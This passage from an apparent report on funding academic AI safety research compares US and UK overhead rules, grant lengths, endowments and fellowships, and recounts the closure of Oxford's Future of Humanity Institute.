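The associations asked for a two-year transition to the FAIR model, according to the American Association of Colleges of Pharmacy's summary, *FAIR Model Short Talking Points* (2025). According to AIP, Congress has written that the model deserves further consideration but told agencies to study alternatives rather than adopt them. The Joint Associations Group hoped to make progress through the 2027 spending bills and raised this with the committees' leaders in its *JAG FY 27 Appropriations Letter*. The House committee's provisions for 2027 instead repeat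 the existing ones, so professors don't yet need to prepare budgets in the new format.

### Full economic cost in the UK

A British project's full economic cost covers the staff and materials it uses, its share of the professor's time and the buildings, and central services. UKRI's *How to include costs in your application* lists IT, human resources, finance and libraries among these services. Applicants give these indirect costs as a single total, which they don't have to justify. UKRI usually pays 80% of the full economic cost and the university pays the rest, though UKRI funds some exceptions in full.

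AISI's promise to cover all eligible costs may not be more generous than UKRI's 80%. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, applicants can claim no overhead, claim 20% of labour costs, or calculate their own figure and submit it for review. The 20% option needs no further documents and speeds up the process. AISI told applicants that eligible overhead can include rent, utilities, shared IT and administrative support. ARIA's *Eligible expenditure guidance* offers a similar choice, but its simple option is 25% of labour costs plus 5% of all other costs.

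A UK project with £200,000 in labour costs, £50,000 in other direct costs and £150,000 for buildings and central services has a full economic cost of £400,000.

| Funder and rule | Funder pays | University must find |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, at 80% of full economic cost | £320,000 | £80,000 |
| ARIA, at 25% of labour and 5% of other costs | £302,500 | £97,500 |
| AISI, at 20% of labour costs | £290,000 | £110,000 |
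| AISI or ARIA, if it accepts the full calculation | £400,000 | £0 |

AISI's simple option would cover 72.5% of this project's full cost, less than UKRI's 80%. The calculated option could bring in another £110,000, so it is probably worth the extra paperwork for a large grant. For a £50,000 grant, a quick decision may be worth more than the extra overhead funding.

In the UK, too, universities have some choice over which costs to count as direct. AISI allows a project manager as a direct cost if they directly support the research, but counts general office staff as overhead. If the project above included £30,000 for a manager, AISI would pay the full salary and, under the 20% option, another £6,000 in overhead. If the university instead counted the manager as part of its central services, it would receive nothing extra, because the 20% rate doesn't depend on what those services cost.

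## Grant length and job security

Few AI safety grants last as long as a PhD. A professor who uses foundation money to take on a student usually has to count on several years of support that no funder has yet agreed to provide.

### Who depends on soft money

In the example group, the postdoc and the engineer have the least job security, because their contracts seldom run past the end of the grant that pays them. PhD students are safer, because US departments often promise them several years of support when they enrol and can offer them teaching posts if a grant ends. The professor has the least at risk, since a US professor with tenure would lose only the summer pay, which is $50,000 in the example. Some research faculty, especially at medical schools, also rely on grants for much of their salary.

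In the UK, a lecturer or professor normally has a permanent post and is paid for the full year. PhD students usually have a studentship, which pays their fees and stipend for three and a half or four years. If their supervisor's grant ends, they may run short of computing time but still get their stipend. British postdocs and engineers have about as little job security as American ones. After four years of successive fixed-term contracts, UK employees usually become permanent by law, but a university can still make them redundant when the grant runs out.

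### How long grants last

A US PhD takes about five years and a postdoc often lasts two or three. The table compares the longest award in each programme with a five-year PhD.

| Programme | Length of award | Longest award as a share of the PhD |
|---|---|---|
| AISI systemic safety grants | About 12 months | 20% |
| Google's 2025 awards | About a year | 20% |
| Alignment Project | 4 to 24 months | 40% |
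| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | 6 months to 2 years | 40% |
| Multi-agent call, 2026 | 1 to 2 years | 40% |
| Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI call, 2026 | 1 to 3 years | 60% |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (closed) | Up to 4 years | 80% |
| ERC Starting Grant | Up to 5 years | 100% |

Most of the specialist AI safety calls offer shorter grants than is usual in US research. Myers and Tham found that the median grant at about 150 leading US research universities was worth $300,000 and lasted three years. Grants longer than six years were very rare. The Berkeley centre's two main grants lasted five years each, which is longer than most but not exceptional.

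Supporting the example group's three PhD students for five years costs $1.2 million. A two-year grant covers $480,000 of that, which leaves $720,000 to find. If costs rise by 4% a year, the remaining three years cost about $810,000.

The professor would need two renewals, one for years three and four and another for year five. If each has an 80% chance of success, the chance of getting both is 64%. With a three-year initial grant, the professor would need only one two-year renewal, and the chance of funding the students to the end would rise to 80%.

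### Covering a gap between grants

Even a short gap in funding can drive people out of research. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied US laboratories that relied on a single R01, the standard NIH research grant. They linked universities' payroll transactions to tax and earnings records, then compared how careers changed in laboratories with and without a funding interruption of more than 30 days. An interruption raised the probability that a staff member was not working in the US by three percentage points, a 40% increase, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the people affected seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish.

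AI researchers get more job offers from companies than most biologists do, so fewer would end up without work. More might leave universities, though, and the study's main measure would miss anyone who moved to a US company. A safety researcher who joins an AI company may continue the same work there, in which case the university group loses more than the field does.

A group can reduce the danger by staggering its grants. Suppose the example group has three grants, each worth $200,000 a year for three years, and they start a year apart. One grant then ends each year, so a single rejection costs the group a third of its budget instead of all of it. Staggering doesn't bring in more money, and the professor has to win a new grant every year. At a success rate of one in five, that takes five applications a year on average, or ten weeks of work if each takes two weeks.

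The professor can also hold a reserve of $57,500, which covers three months' pay for the postdoc and the engineer. This usually has to be saved from gifts or start-up money, because federal agencies only reimburse costs that a university has already incurred. Holding the reserve also reduces the research the professor can fund, since the same money would employ the postdoc for more than seven months.

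Teaching posts can protect the students but take time from their research. If teaching fills 20 hours of a 50-hour week, a student loses 40% of their research time, or about three and a half months over a nine-month academic year. The three students together lose nearly 11 months. The professor avoids up to $180,000 in student costs if the department has three posts to offer.

A no-cost extension gives a group more time to spend what is left of a grant, but no new money. If the example group's postdoc starts six months late on a two-year grant, $45,000 budgeted for their pay is left at the end, and a six-month extension would let them finish the full two years. The extension wouldn't help the students and the engineer, because the group has already spent the money budgeted for them. Professors can't always rely on getting an extension. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners in the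 multi-agent call, for example, decide on extensions case by case and tell applicants to propose work they can finish on time.

### Slow contracts and hiring rules

Late starts are common because a university usually can't hire anyone until it has signed the grant agreement and opened an account. Suppose a two-year grant begins on 1 January. The paperwork takes a month, advertising and interviews take three, and the chosen postdoc must give two months' notice. They arrive on 1 July with 18 months of funding left. If they start looking for their next job nine months before the money ends, the group gets only nine months of their full attention.

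International grants can take longer. Schmidt Sciences must confirm that a foreign university counts as a charity under US law, and a new check can take up to 90 days. The AI Security Institute gave winners of its Alignment Project a week to review and return the funding agreement, which is quick by university standards.

When a funder pays in arrears, as AISI does, a cautious department may refuse to advertise a job before the funder has signed. US universities sometimes let a professor start spending early if the department guarantees the cost. Guaranteeing two months of the example engineer's pay would put about $23,000 of the department's money at risk. A department with a small budget may refuse, and a good candidate may not wait for the funder to sign.

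Some universities can't advertise a postdoc position until they have all the money for the contract. Schmidt Sciences normally pays in yearly instalments, but it will consider paying several years of a postdoc's salary in advance if the university can show that it has such a rule. A professor should ask for this before accepting the award, because otherwise a three-year project may only support one-year contracts.

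Engineers are hard to keep even when funding is secure. The example engineer's salary of about $108,000 is at least $42,000 below Granted AI's range for median industry pay. A foundation may cover the difference, but the university's salary scale may not allow it. The Berkeley centre partly avoided this problem because a separate nonprofit, BERI, employed machine learning researchers to work with it. Not every university will accept this arrangement.

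### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lost most of its staff while it still had millions of pounds to spend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with three years of initial funding, to study humanity's long-term prospects. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, and later built a large AI governance team.

Money was the main constraint on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at first. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had only three salaried researchers besides its director in its early years, and that they took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. Up to 2016, about 60% of its funding came from the Oxford Martin School, a research school within the University of Oxford, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin, and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy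 gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak, FHI had around 40 staff.

But FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring. The faculty had few administrators to handle recruitment, and in 2020 it froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. It allowed occasional exceptions to the hiring freeze, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Much of the £13.3 million was never spent.

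A hiring freeze quickly shrinks a group that uses short contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford generally hired people for two or three years. If 40 people have two-and-a-half-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, 16 contracts expire every year, so a freeze shrinks the group without the university dismissing anyone. FHI's AI governance team, by then its largest, left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. By June 2022, FHI's headcount was back to its 2017 level.

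According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, told Ough he learned of the closure in March, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer.

FHI's staff mostly blame the faculty's bureaucracy. Sandberg writes that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. A funder also offered to expand an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

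Oxford has said much less about the closure. In its public statement, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised FHI's contribution to the field. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

Bostrom also asked whether the decision was related to an offensive email about race that he wrote in 1996 and made public, with an apology, in January 2023. The university said it was not. It had suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist. During the suspension he couldn't contact his colleagues, and the university wouldn't discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for the director.

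Some former staff think FHI was partly responsible for its own problems. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former colleague, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg accepts that the institute put too little effort into those relations. Ough, writing in November 2024, notes that the Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventionally academic group, had survived in the same faculty. Difficult administration alone therefore doesn't explain the closure. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers weren't philosophers.

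Sandberg concludes that long-term, flexible funding is worth more than a large amount of money. FHI's last years suggest that a group also needs a host willing to let it spend the money. Before making a large grant, a funder could ask who can freeze hiring, how many appointments the department can process in a year, and whether the grant could move with the group. FHI's leaders discussed moving to the physics department, joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, but none of these plans succeeded. They would have had a stronger position if they had agreed on an exit with the funder and the university in 2018, when relations were better.

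### Evidence on longer grants

The best-known evidence for longer funding comes from medicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US research charity, with scientists funded by NIH. HHMI supports people for longer, tolerates early failures and gives them more freedom to change their plans. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and pay for more specific projects. The HHMI scientists produced more high-impact papers and were more likely to change direction. They also produced more papers with little impact, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

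Grant length is only one possible reason for the difference. HHMI's awards are also larger and less restrictive, so the study can't show what a longer grant would achieve without the extra money and freedom. The scientists HHMI chooses are a small elite who may have had promising ideas or other advantages that the comparison didn't capture. The science blog Nintil calls the reported effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that Azoulay himself is unsure how well HHMI's model would work on a larger scale.

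The comparison is also a poor match for AI safety. According to Nintil, HHMI's awards now last seven years and NIH's R01 grants five, so even the shorter of the two could support a student for a whole PhD. A two-year grant to an AI safety group would run out before a student finished, which is a more basic problem than having to reapply after five years. The study therefore can't show how much a group would gain from having five-year grants instead of two-year ones.

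Myers and Tham randomly varied both the length and size of hypothetical grants to separate their effects. Changing either by 15–30% altered the probability that a professor would choose a particular research strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors with longer grants did feel less need to work fast, which could help in AI safety if it gave researchers more time to check whether a method works.

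The professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average, they would give up only about $50,000 of a grant to make it last another year. Myers and Tham model the value of a grant as proportional to A^γ × D^(1−γ), where A is the amount, D is the duration and γ is about 0.8. Under this model, a 1% increase in the amount is worth four times as much as a 1% increase in the duration, and a professor would be equally happy with $1.2 million over two years or about $1.08 million over three.

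The two grants would affect the example group's staff very differently. The first provides $600,000 a year, enough to employ everyone for two years. The second provides about $361,000 a year, so the group would have to find other money for the postdoc and the engineer or do without them. Myers and Tham surveyed professors, whose own jobs usually continue after a grant ends. Postdocs might well value an extra year more, but the survey didn't include them.

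The Australian Academy of Science wants national grants to last at least three years and ideally four, according to mivision's *Call for Longer Research Grants* (2025). The academy argues that shorter grants reduce productivity and burden early- and mid-career researchers with administration. The study of NIH funding gaps provides stronger evidence for the academy's concern about careers than the HHMI study does for claims about scientific breakthroughs.

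### Why funders keep grants short

Short grants let a funder support more groups. With $6 million, a foundation could pay the direct costs of two groups like the example for five years, or five groups for two years. If it can't yet tell which groups are good, starting with five and renewing the best may produce better research. FHI used a similar argument for its own short contracts. Sandberg writes that it was almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on unusual candidates. It offered extensions to perhaps 30% of the people it hired.

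Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a series of shorter grants with milestones can provide the benefits of a long one. Its examples include the Human Genome Project and the Apollo programme, which took years but produced results that funders could assess along the way. This is a good argument for reviewing long projects regularly but a weaker one for short contracts, because a student can't easily pause a PhD while a funder decides on the next grant. Both examples were also national programmes with far more political support than a professor's group can expect.

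AI also changes faster than most fields. A student who started a PhD on language models in autumn 2021 was a year into it when ChatGPT appeared. ARIA cancelled its planned machine learning team because the field was changing so quickly. A funder that expects the most important decisions about AI within three years may also see little value in paying for research in year five.

These reasons support keeping topics flexible more than keeping jobs insecure. A funder can promise a student five years of support and still let the professor change the project every year. The harder problem is that the funder's income is uncertain, particularly if it depends on the value of AI companies' shares. A foundation that makes five-year commitments when its income is high may have little left for new groups if that income falls.

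A cheaper compromise would be to guarantee a final year of pay for the people who most need it. Suppose a foundation gives the example group a two-year grant and promises that, if it doesn't renew, it will pay the three students and the postdoc for one more year. The extra year would cost $330,000. If the chance of non-renewal is 20%, the expected cost is $66,000, or 5.5% of the $1.2 million grant. The foundation could still drop a weak project, and the postdoc would have a year to find another job. A first-year student would still need two more years of funding but would have much more time to find it.

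## Endowments and named gifts

An endowment can free a group from having to renew its funding, but the example group would need about $13.3 million, or 22 times its annual budget. At that size, an annual payout of 4.5% would cover the group's $600,000 in direct costs.

### How an endowment pays

Universities usually invest their endowed funds together and base each year's payout on the average value over the past few years, so a group has some warning when markets fall. If the $13.3 million lost a quarter of its value and never recovered, the annual payout would fall gradually from $600,000 to $450,000 over several years. The group would eventually lose slightly more each year than the engineer's pay, but the professor could let a contract run out instead of dismissing someone.

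Inflation is a slower problem. If the group's costs grow by 4% a year, the fund has to earn 8.5% after fees to pay out 4.5% and still keep up with costs. If it earns 6.5%, the capital grows by only 2% a year. After 20 years the payout would be about $892,000, or 68% of the group's $1.31 million cost. The university could start with a more cautious payout of 3.5%, but then the donor would have to give $17.1 million.

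The donor's agreement with the university sets the fund's purpose and usually its name. It should also cover administrative details, such as who spends the payout while a post is vacant. In most US states, a university can change the purpose with the donor's consent, or ask a court to change it if the original purpose has become impractical.

Many large named gifts aren't endowments. A university may spend the money over five or ten years or use it to construct a building. The $25 million described in Carnegie Mellon University's *Announcing $25 Million Investment in Computational Biology* (2023) was split between an endowment for the department and funding for its new home. Only the endowment produces a payout, so a gift's size is a poor guide to the yearly income it will provide.

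### What an endowed chair costs

An endowed chair is a professorship funded by its own endowment. Barone's *$13.7M gift establishes endowed Computer Science chair focused on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Georgetown University received $13.7 million for a computer science chair focused on AI. At a 4.5% annual payout, the endowment would pay about $616,500 a year, a little more than the example group's direct costs. The gift was one of the largest the department had ever received, according to the student newspaper The Hoya, so many chairs probably cost less.

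The University of Chicago is trying to raise nearly $200 million to recruit and support 20 scholars who work on AI in many fields, according to Observer. That comes to just under $10 million per scholar, though this is not an advertised minimum. A chair alone could cost less, because the money will also support other AI research and teaching, and some of it may not be endowed.

A new endowed chair doesn't always increase research. A professor paid $180,000 costs about $225,000 with benefits. If Georgetown gave the chair to someone it already employed and used the payout for their salary and benefits, it would free $225,000 a year of its own money for any purpose. A donor who wants more safety research could ask the university to keep paying the professor and spend the whole payout on students, postdocs and engineers.

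### Gifts to Cambridge, Binghamton and Carnegie Mellon

| | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Center for AI Responsibility and Research, Binghamton | School of Computer Science, Carnegie Mellon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £10 million | $30 million in gifts, plus $25 million in state capital money | $500 million |
| Term | About ten years | Not published | Not published |
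| Purpose | The long-term effects of AI | Safety, security and transparency of AI | Computer science in general |
| Control | A university centre with three partner universities | A state university; the lead donor also chairs the consortium that supplies its computing | The university; the donor joins its board |
| Committed to safety | One of six initial projects was on alignment; amounts not published | Most of the stated mission, defined broadly | Nothing announced |

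The Leverhulme Trust's grant to Cambridge was large for its time. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes a centre that Cambridge shared with Oxford, Imperial College London and UC Berkeley. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, set out the centre's work "over the next decade". The Future of Life Institute put the grant at about $15 million, or $1.5 million a year for the four universities. Stuart Russell received $1.5 million over ten years from the trust in 2016, which was probably Berkeley's share of the grant.

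The centre's six initial projects covered alignment, but also policy, autonomous weapons, kinds of intelligence and whether AI systems could count as persons, according to Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility*. An equal split would have given alignment about £1.7 million over the decade. The actual split could have been very different, since philosophers cost much less than a machine learning group.

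The centre is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which launched in November 2023 and houses two other centres, including one on existential risk. The institute still listed the centre in July 2026, when the original ten years were nearly over. The institute now runs master's and doctoral programmes that could help to support academic posts, and the centre has a page on Cambridge's fundraising website. It's unclear how much money has replaced the Leverhulme grant, or where it came from.

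Binghamton's centre is much closer to AI safety. A group of donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton alumnus and co-founder of Bloomberg LP, gave $30 million, according to *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) from the State University of New York, to which Binghamton belongs. Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* describes the gift as "operating dollars", which the university will spend on the centre's leadership, researchers and projects. The $30 million would pay the direct costs of ten groups like the example for five years, or five groups for ten years. As an endowment, it would support just over two.

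SUNY says an earlier institute of this kind, its computational science institute at Stony Brook, opened in 2012 with an endowment from Jim and Marilyn Simons.

The centre's research plans cover the security of AI systems, interpretability, alignment with human values, and making scientific work with AI repeatable. Most of that fits a broad definition of safety. But Binghamton's examples of existing research include clickbait, hate speech and robots for people with impaired vision, so a funder worried about catastrophic risks shouldn't count the whole $30 million as safety funding. Neither the university nor the state has published a budget by topic.

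Governor Kathy Hochul expanded the centre's role in November 2026, relaunching it as New York's body for testing AI systems. More than 80 scientists from across the state will contribute. Its interim directors come from other universities. Greg Morrisett is dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia's executive vice president for research, according to ABC Color's *Nueva York crea el primer centro estatal de EE.UU* (2026). Morrisett wants the centre to do safety research on preventing AI agents from escaping their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose, which leaves out unreleased models.

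Carnegie Mellon's $500 million is part of a $3 billion gift from Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel. Another $500 million will go to the university's other priorities in Pittsburgh and $2 billion to a new campus in Miami. The computer science school will take Griffin's name, according to CBS News' *Carnegie Mellon University gets $3 billion gift to build new Miami campus*. The university hasn't announced how much of the money it will endow, and it hasn't set any aside for safety.

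If the university endowed the whole $500 million, a 4.5% payout would provide $22.5 million a year, enough for 37 groups like the example. Some of the Carnegie Mellon professors who already work on AI safety may well benefit, but they will have to compete for the money with every other part of computer science.

### Why safety has attracted few endowments

At least four US universities announced gifts of $100 million or more for AI or computing in 2026. Besides Carnegie Mellon's, they were $750 million at the University of Texas at Austin, $200 million at the University of Southern California (USC) and $100 million at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. None of the four is mainly for safety. Together they total $1.55 billion, not far below the $1.8 billion that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects for all AI safety philanthropy that year. That total overstates the money for AI research,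 because the Texas gift will also pay for a hospital, scholarships and student housing.

Safety donors may avoid endowments because they expect AI to transform the world soon and see little point in paying for research in 2060. This fits Coefficient Giving's view that money is worth more today than in two years. But it doesn't fully explain why the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave the Berkeley centre a five-year grant instead of an endowment in 2016, when AI was far less capable. Another reason for foundations to avoid endowments is that they can't stop funding an endowed group that later does poor work.

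The field's youth is a weaker explanation. A university may hesitate to create a permanent post in a subject with few senior candidates. But Carnegie Mellon University says the law firm K&L Gates gave it $10 million in 2016 to endow work on ethics and computing. That subject was also young, and the endowment now supports two professorships. Several of the recent large gifts also went to colleges that universities had just created.

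Universities have their own reasons to seek gifts for broad AI programmes rather than safety groups. In 2025, 2% of donors gave 89% of the money that US universities raised, according to Nadworny's *Carnegie Mellon University receives $3B gift from donor* (2026). Many of these very rich donors give to a university they attended, and fundraisers can offer them a school or a building with their name on it. A broad AI programme also helps more departments than a safety group would. USC's president wants to hire people who can use AI in medicine, business and entertainment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A historic $200-million USC gift from Nvidia board member*. The donor, Mark Stevens, worried that universities would be "left behind" without more investment in AI. He also said they should understand its dangers, so he might have been open to a proposal that included safety.

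Secunda's gift, the largest academic gift in Binghamton's history, suggests that alumni will pay for safety research when a university makes it the main purpose. One case can't show how many other donors would do the same, but it counts against the idea that safety is too obscure or gloomy to attract them, and universities may rarely have asked them to fund it.

### Endowing one group or spending the money now

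A donor with $13.3 million could support the example group indefinitely or pay for about 22 group-years of research at once. If the endowment kept its value, it would match the research funded by immediate spending after about 22 years and fund more after that.

The choice therefore depends on how long safety research will stay useful. Suppose each year there is a fixed chance, p, that further research stops mattering, perhaps because AI companies have already made the decisions it could have influenced. The endowment's expected number of useful group-years is then 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, which equals 1/p. If p is 4.5%, the same as the payout rate, that is about 22 group-years and the two options are equal, while a higher p favours spending now.

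| Use of the $13.3 million | Groups supported | Useful group-years if p is 2% | Useful group-years if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endow at a 4.5% payout | 1, indefinitely | 50 | 10 |
| Spend evenly over ten years | 2.8 | 26 | 18 |
| Spend within a year | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The table assumes that unspent money earns 4.5 percentage points more than the growth in the group's costs, which is optimistic. With the 6.5% return and 4% cost growth from the earlier example, the endowment's 50 useful group-years would fall to about 26.

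The table also overstates the benefit of immediate spending, because nobody could recruit 22 good groups for a single year when students need about five. A more realistic plan would support five groups for five years, and even that might be hard if the best professors already had enough money.

An endowment makes most sense for a donor who expects AI to develop slowly, or who thinks that other safety funders will lose interest. It also suits research that companies and governments will always need, such as independent testing. Spending now is better if good groups are short of money today and people newly rich from AI will pay for later work. Early research can also help later researchers by ruling out methods that don't work or training the people who will lead future groups.

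A donor who is unsure about timing could give the money over ten years, as the Leverhulme Trust did. If p is 10%, this gets most of the benefit of immediate spending. If p is 2%, it loses nearly half the value of an endowment, but the donor could reduce that loss by agreeing to endow whatever money remained after five years if the research still looked useful.

### How a gift can go wrong

A gift can stop serving the donor's purpose without anyone breaking the agreement. If a donor endows a chair in "artificial intelligence" for a safety researcher, the university can appoint a computer vision specialist when the researcher retires. A very narrow purpose can also fail, because a chair in the alignment of language models may make little sense in 2060. It would be safer to define the purpose as preventing serious harm from AI systems and let each holder choose the methods.

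Donors can also gain influence outside the terms of the gift. Griffin is joining Carnegie Mellon's board. Stevens is already a trustee of USC, sits on Nvidia's board and owes much of his wealth to Nvidia shares. A professor who wants to publish criticism of a trustee's company might reasonably feel nervous, though none of this shows that either man will interfere with research. Secunda chairs the board of Empire AI, the consortium whose computers the Binghamton centre will use. If the centre fell out with him, it could have trouble with both its funding and its computing.

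Governments attach conditions as well. In return for $25 million in capital money, Binghamton must change its branding to match SUNY's name and logo. That shouldn't affect the research, but the money is less certain than the January announcement implied. Binghamton calls it "proposed" and says it is still asking the state to pay for a permanent building. For now the centre is in an office building that the university bought in December 2025. The planned building would have 150,000 square feet, according to *New AI Center proposed to be built on parking lot* in the student newspaper, Pipe Dream. At $25 million that's about $167 a square foot, which is very low for a research building, so the money probably covers only the first of three planned phases.

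Matching gifts carry a similar risk. At Chicago, Joe Mansueto and Rika Yoshida gave $50 million to encourage other donors to provide the remaining $150 million or so. If nobody else gives, the university could afford about five scholars instead of 20. For the example group, a donor might give half of the $13.3 million and expect the university to raise the rest. Without the match, the payout would be $300,000 a year, enough for the three students but not the postdoc or the engineer. The donor and the university should agree in advance whether the university would then run a smaller group or spend the capital over a fixed period.

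A permanent income also can't protect a group from its own university's restrictions. The Future of Humanity Institute had millions of pounds it couldn't use because its faculty had frozen hiring, and an endowment would have left it with the same problem. A donor could require in the agreement that the fund move to another university if the first one stops filling the posts. Universities will resist such a clause, and the best time to ask for it is before signing.

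## Choosing between established professors and junior researchers

A donor who decides to spend money now, rather than endow it, must choose between paying a well-known machine learning professor to do some safety work and backing a student, postdoc or new professor who is already committed to safety research. The professor can start sooner and train more people, but might have done some of the work anyway. The junior researcher costs less but may have nowhere to do the work.

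### What established professors offer

An established professor already has a salary, students, computers and the right to lead grants. If a professor with eight students moves two of them to safety research, the funder pays about $160,000 a year for two people who know how to run experiments, and the university covers most of their supervisor's salary. A well-known professor's reference also helps those students get academic jobs, where they can train others.

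Few professors are both highly regarded and already interested in the dangers of AI, as Stuart Russell was. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy encouraged applications even from people who had barely thought about the call's topics.

Tenured professors can also fail at a project without losing their jobs, which fits Myers and Tham's finding about tenure and risk-taking. A funder that wants an unusual project may therefore do better with a tenured professor than with someone who needs publications to keep a job.

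The main worry about funding professors is that the money will pay for something else. A professor may relabel existing work as safety research, as can happen with calls for proposals, or use the grant for safety research the group had already planned and spend the savings on another subject. Professors also have many interests, so a safety funder can't assume that a professor's next project will be about safety too. For example, Philip Torr, who leads the OpenAI-funded project at Oxford, also holds a senior fellowship from AI2050, a Schmidt Sciences programme for research that could make AI hugely beneficial by 2050. According to Schmidt Sciences (2025), he will use the fellowship to build a system that can reason about history, which fits AI2050's broad aims.

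### What junior researchers offer

A junior researcher who already works on safety doesn't need to be persuaded to take up the subject, and costs much less than an established professor. In the example group, $50,000 pays for two months of the professor's summer or more than seven months of a PhD student's time.

The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* says applicants must plan to study how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or how to prevent one. Work on stopping self-driving cars from crashing doesn't count unless it is part of a coherent plan for reducing the risk of such a catastrophe.

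Fellows also promise that if they join Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of finishing, they will give half of their pay, including any shares, to charity. The institute considers it harmful on balance to join a company that is racing to build human-level AI without pushing for strong regulation, even to work on safety. The promise probably deters people who mainly want a route into industry, but it may also deter good researchers. A funder who thinks company safety teams do useful work would see little point in it. It's unclear how many fellows have taken such jobs or kept the promise.

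On science funding more generally, the sociologist Thijs Bol suggested in a 2018 interview with the University of Amsterdam that smaller grants for more people might be a more efficient way to give talented young researchers a chance. He also questioned whether funders should treat earlier awards as a sign of merit.

But many universities don't let students or postdocs lead a grant. A student in a department with no safety researchers needs a supervisor who will take on an unfamiliar topic, and may end up working on whatever the supervisor's other grants pay for. A postdoc has perhaps three years to find a permanent post in a subject that few departments have considered hiring in.

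A funder can sometimes support an established professor and a junior researcher together, as OpenAI did with Torr and his doctoral student Constantin Venhoff. When a funder pays for a committed student in an established group, the student chooses the topic and the professor supervises the work.

### Fellowships and start-up packages

AI2050 funds both senior and junior researchers. Schmidt Sciences (2024) named 25 fellows who would share up to $12 million over two years. Nineteen of them held early-career fellowships worth up to $300,000 each, according to Schmidt Futures. If all 19 received the maximum, the six senior fellows would average about $1.05 million each. The 2025 class has 21 early-career and seven senior fellows, who will share more than $18 million over three years.

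The programme's 21 "early career" researchers are mostly new professors. Eighteen are assistant professors, including three who had yet to start. The programme also covers much more than safety. Judging by their descriptions, three of the seven senior projects are clearly connected to safety: Dawn Song's tools for proving that code is secure, Surya Ganguli's theory of how models learn and reason, and Sheila McIlraith's work on systems that take people's welfare into account. The others include an AI chemist.

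New professors could also request a start-up package in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, as could candidates who were still looking for a post and might go into industry instead. Such a grant can pay for a new group's first students before the professor has a record of winning grants. But the university may cut its own offer in response. If it planned to provide $500,000 and reduces this to $300,000 after a foundation promises $400,000, the professor gains only $200,000. A funder can avoid this by waiting for the university's written offer before promising money.

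Students applying in late 2026 have fewer options than they did a year earlier. The Future of Life Institute took no applications that autumn while it reassessed its fellowships, and has given no date for reopening them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship* is open until 20 December. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or about 6%. Only the top candidates receive money for living costs, so most fellows will need a stipend from elsewhere. In its first round, the foundation had also offered to cover tuition, with yearly renewals until the end of the PhD.

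| Programme | For whom | Support | Length | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy start-up packages | New professors | No separate limit; the call's grants ran from $50,000 to $5 million | Not published | The 2025 call has closed |
| AI2050 senior fellowship | Established researchers | About $1 million in 2024, by the estimate above | 2 years in 2024, 3 years in 2025 | The 2025 class still has funding |
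| AI2050 early-career fellowship | Mostly new professors | Up to $300,000 in 2024 | 2 years in 2024, 3 years in 2025 | The 2025 class still has funding |
| Future of Life Institute postdoctoral fellowship | Postdocs | $80,000 a year, plus a $10,000 research fund | Not published | Paused |
| Future of Life Institute PhD fellowship | PhD students | $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, plus a $10,000 research fund | 5 years, with extensions possible | Paused |
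| Cooperative AI PhD fellowship | PhD students | Computing and conference budgets; up to $40,000 a year for a few | Up to 3 years for the living costs | Open |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | PhD students | $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, plus $10,000 a year for research | Up to 5 years | No class since 2022 |

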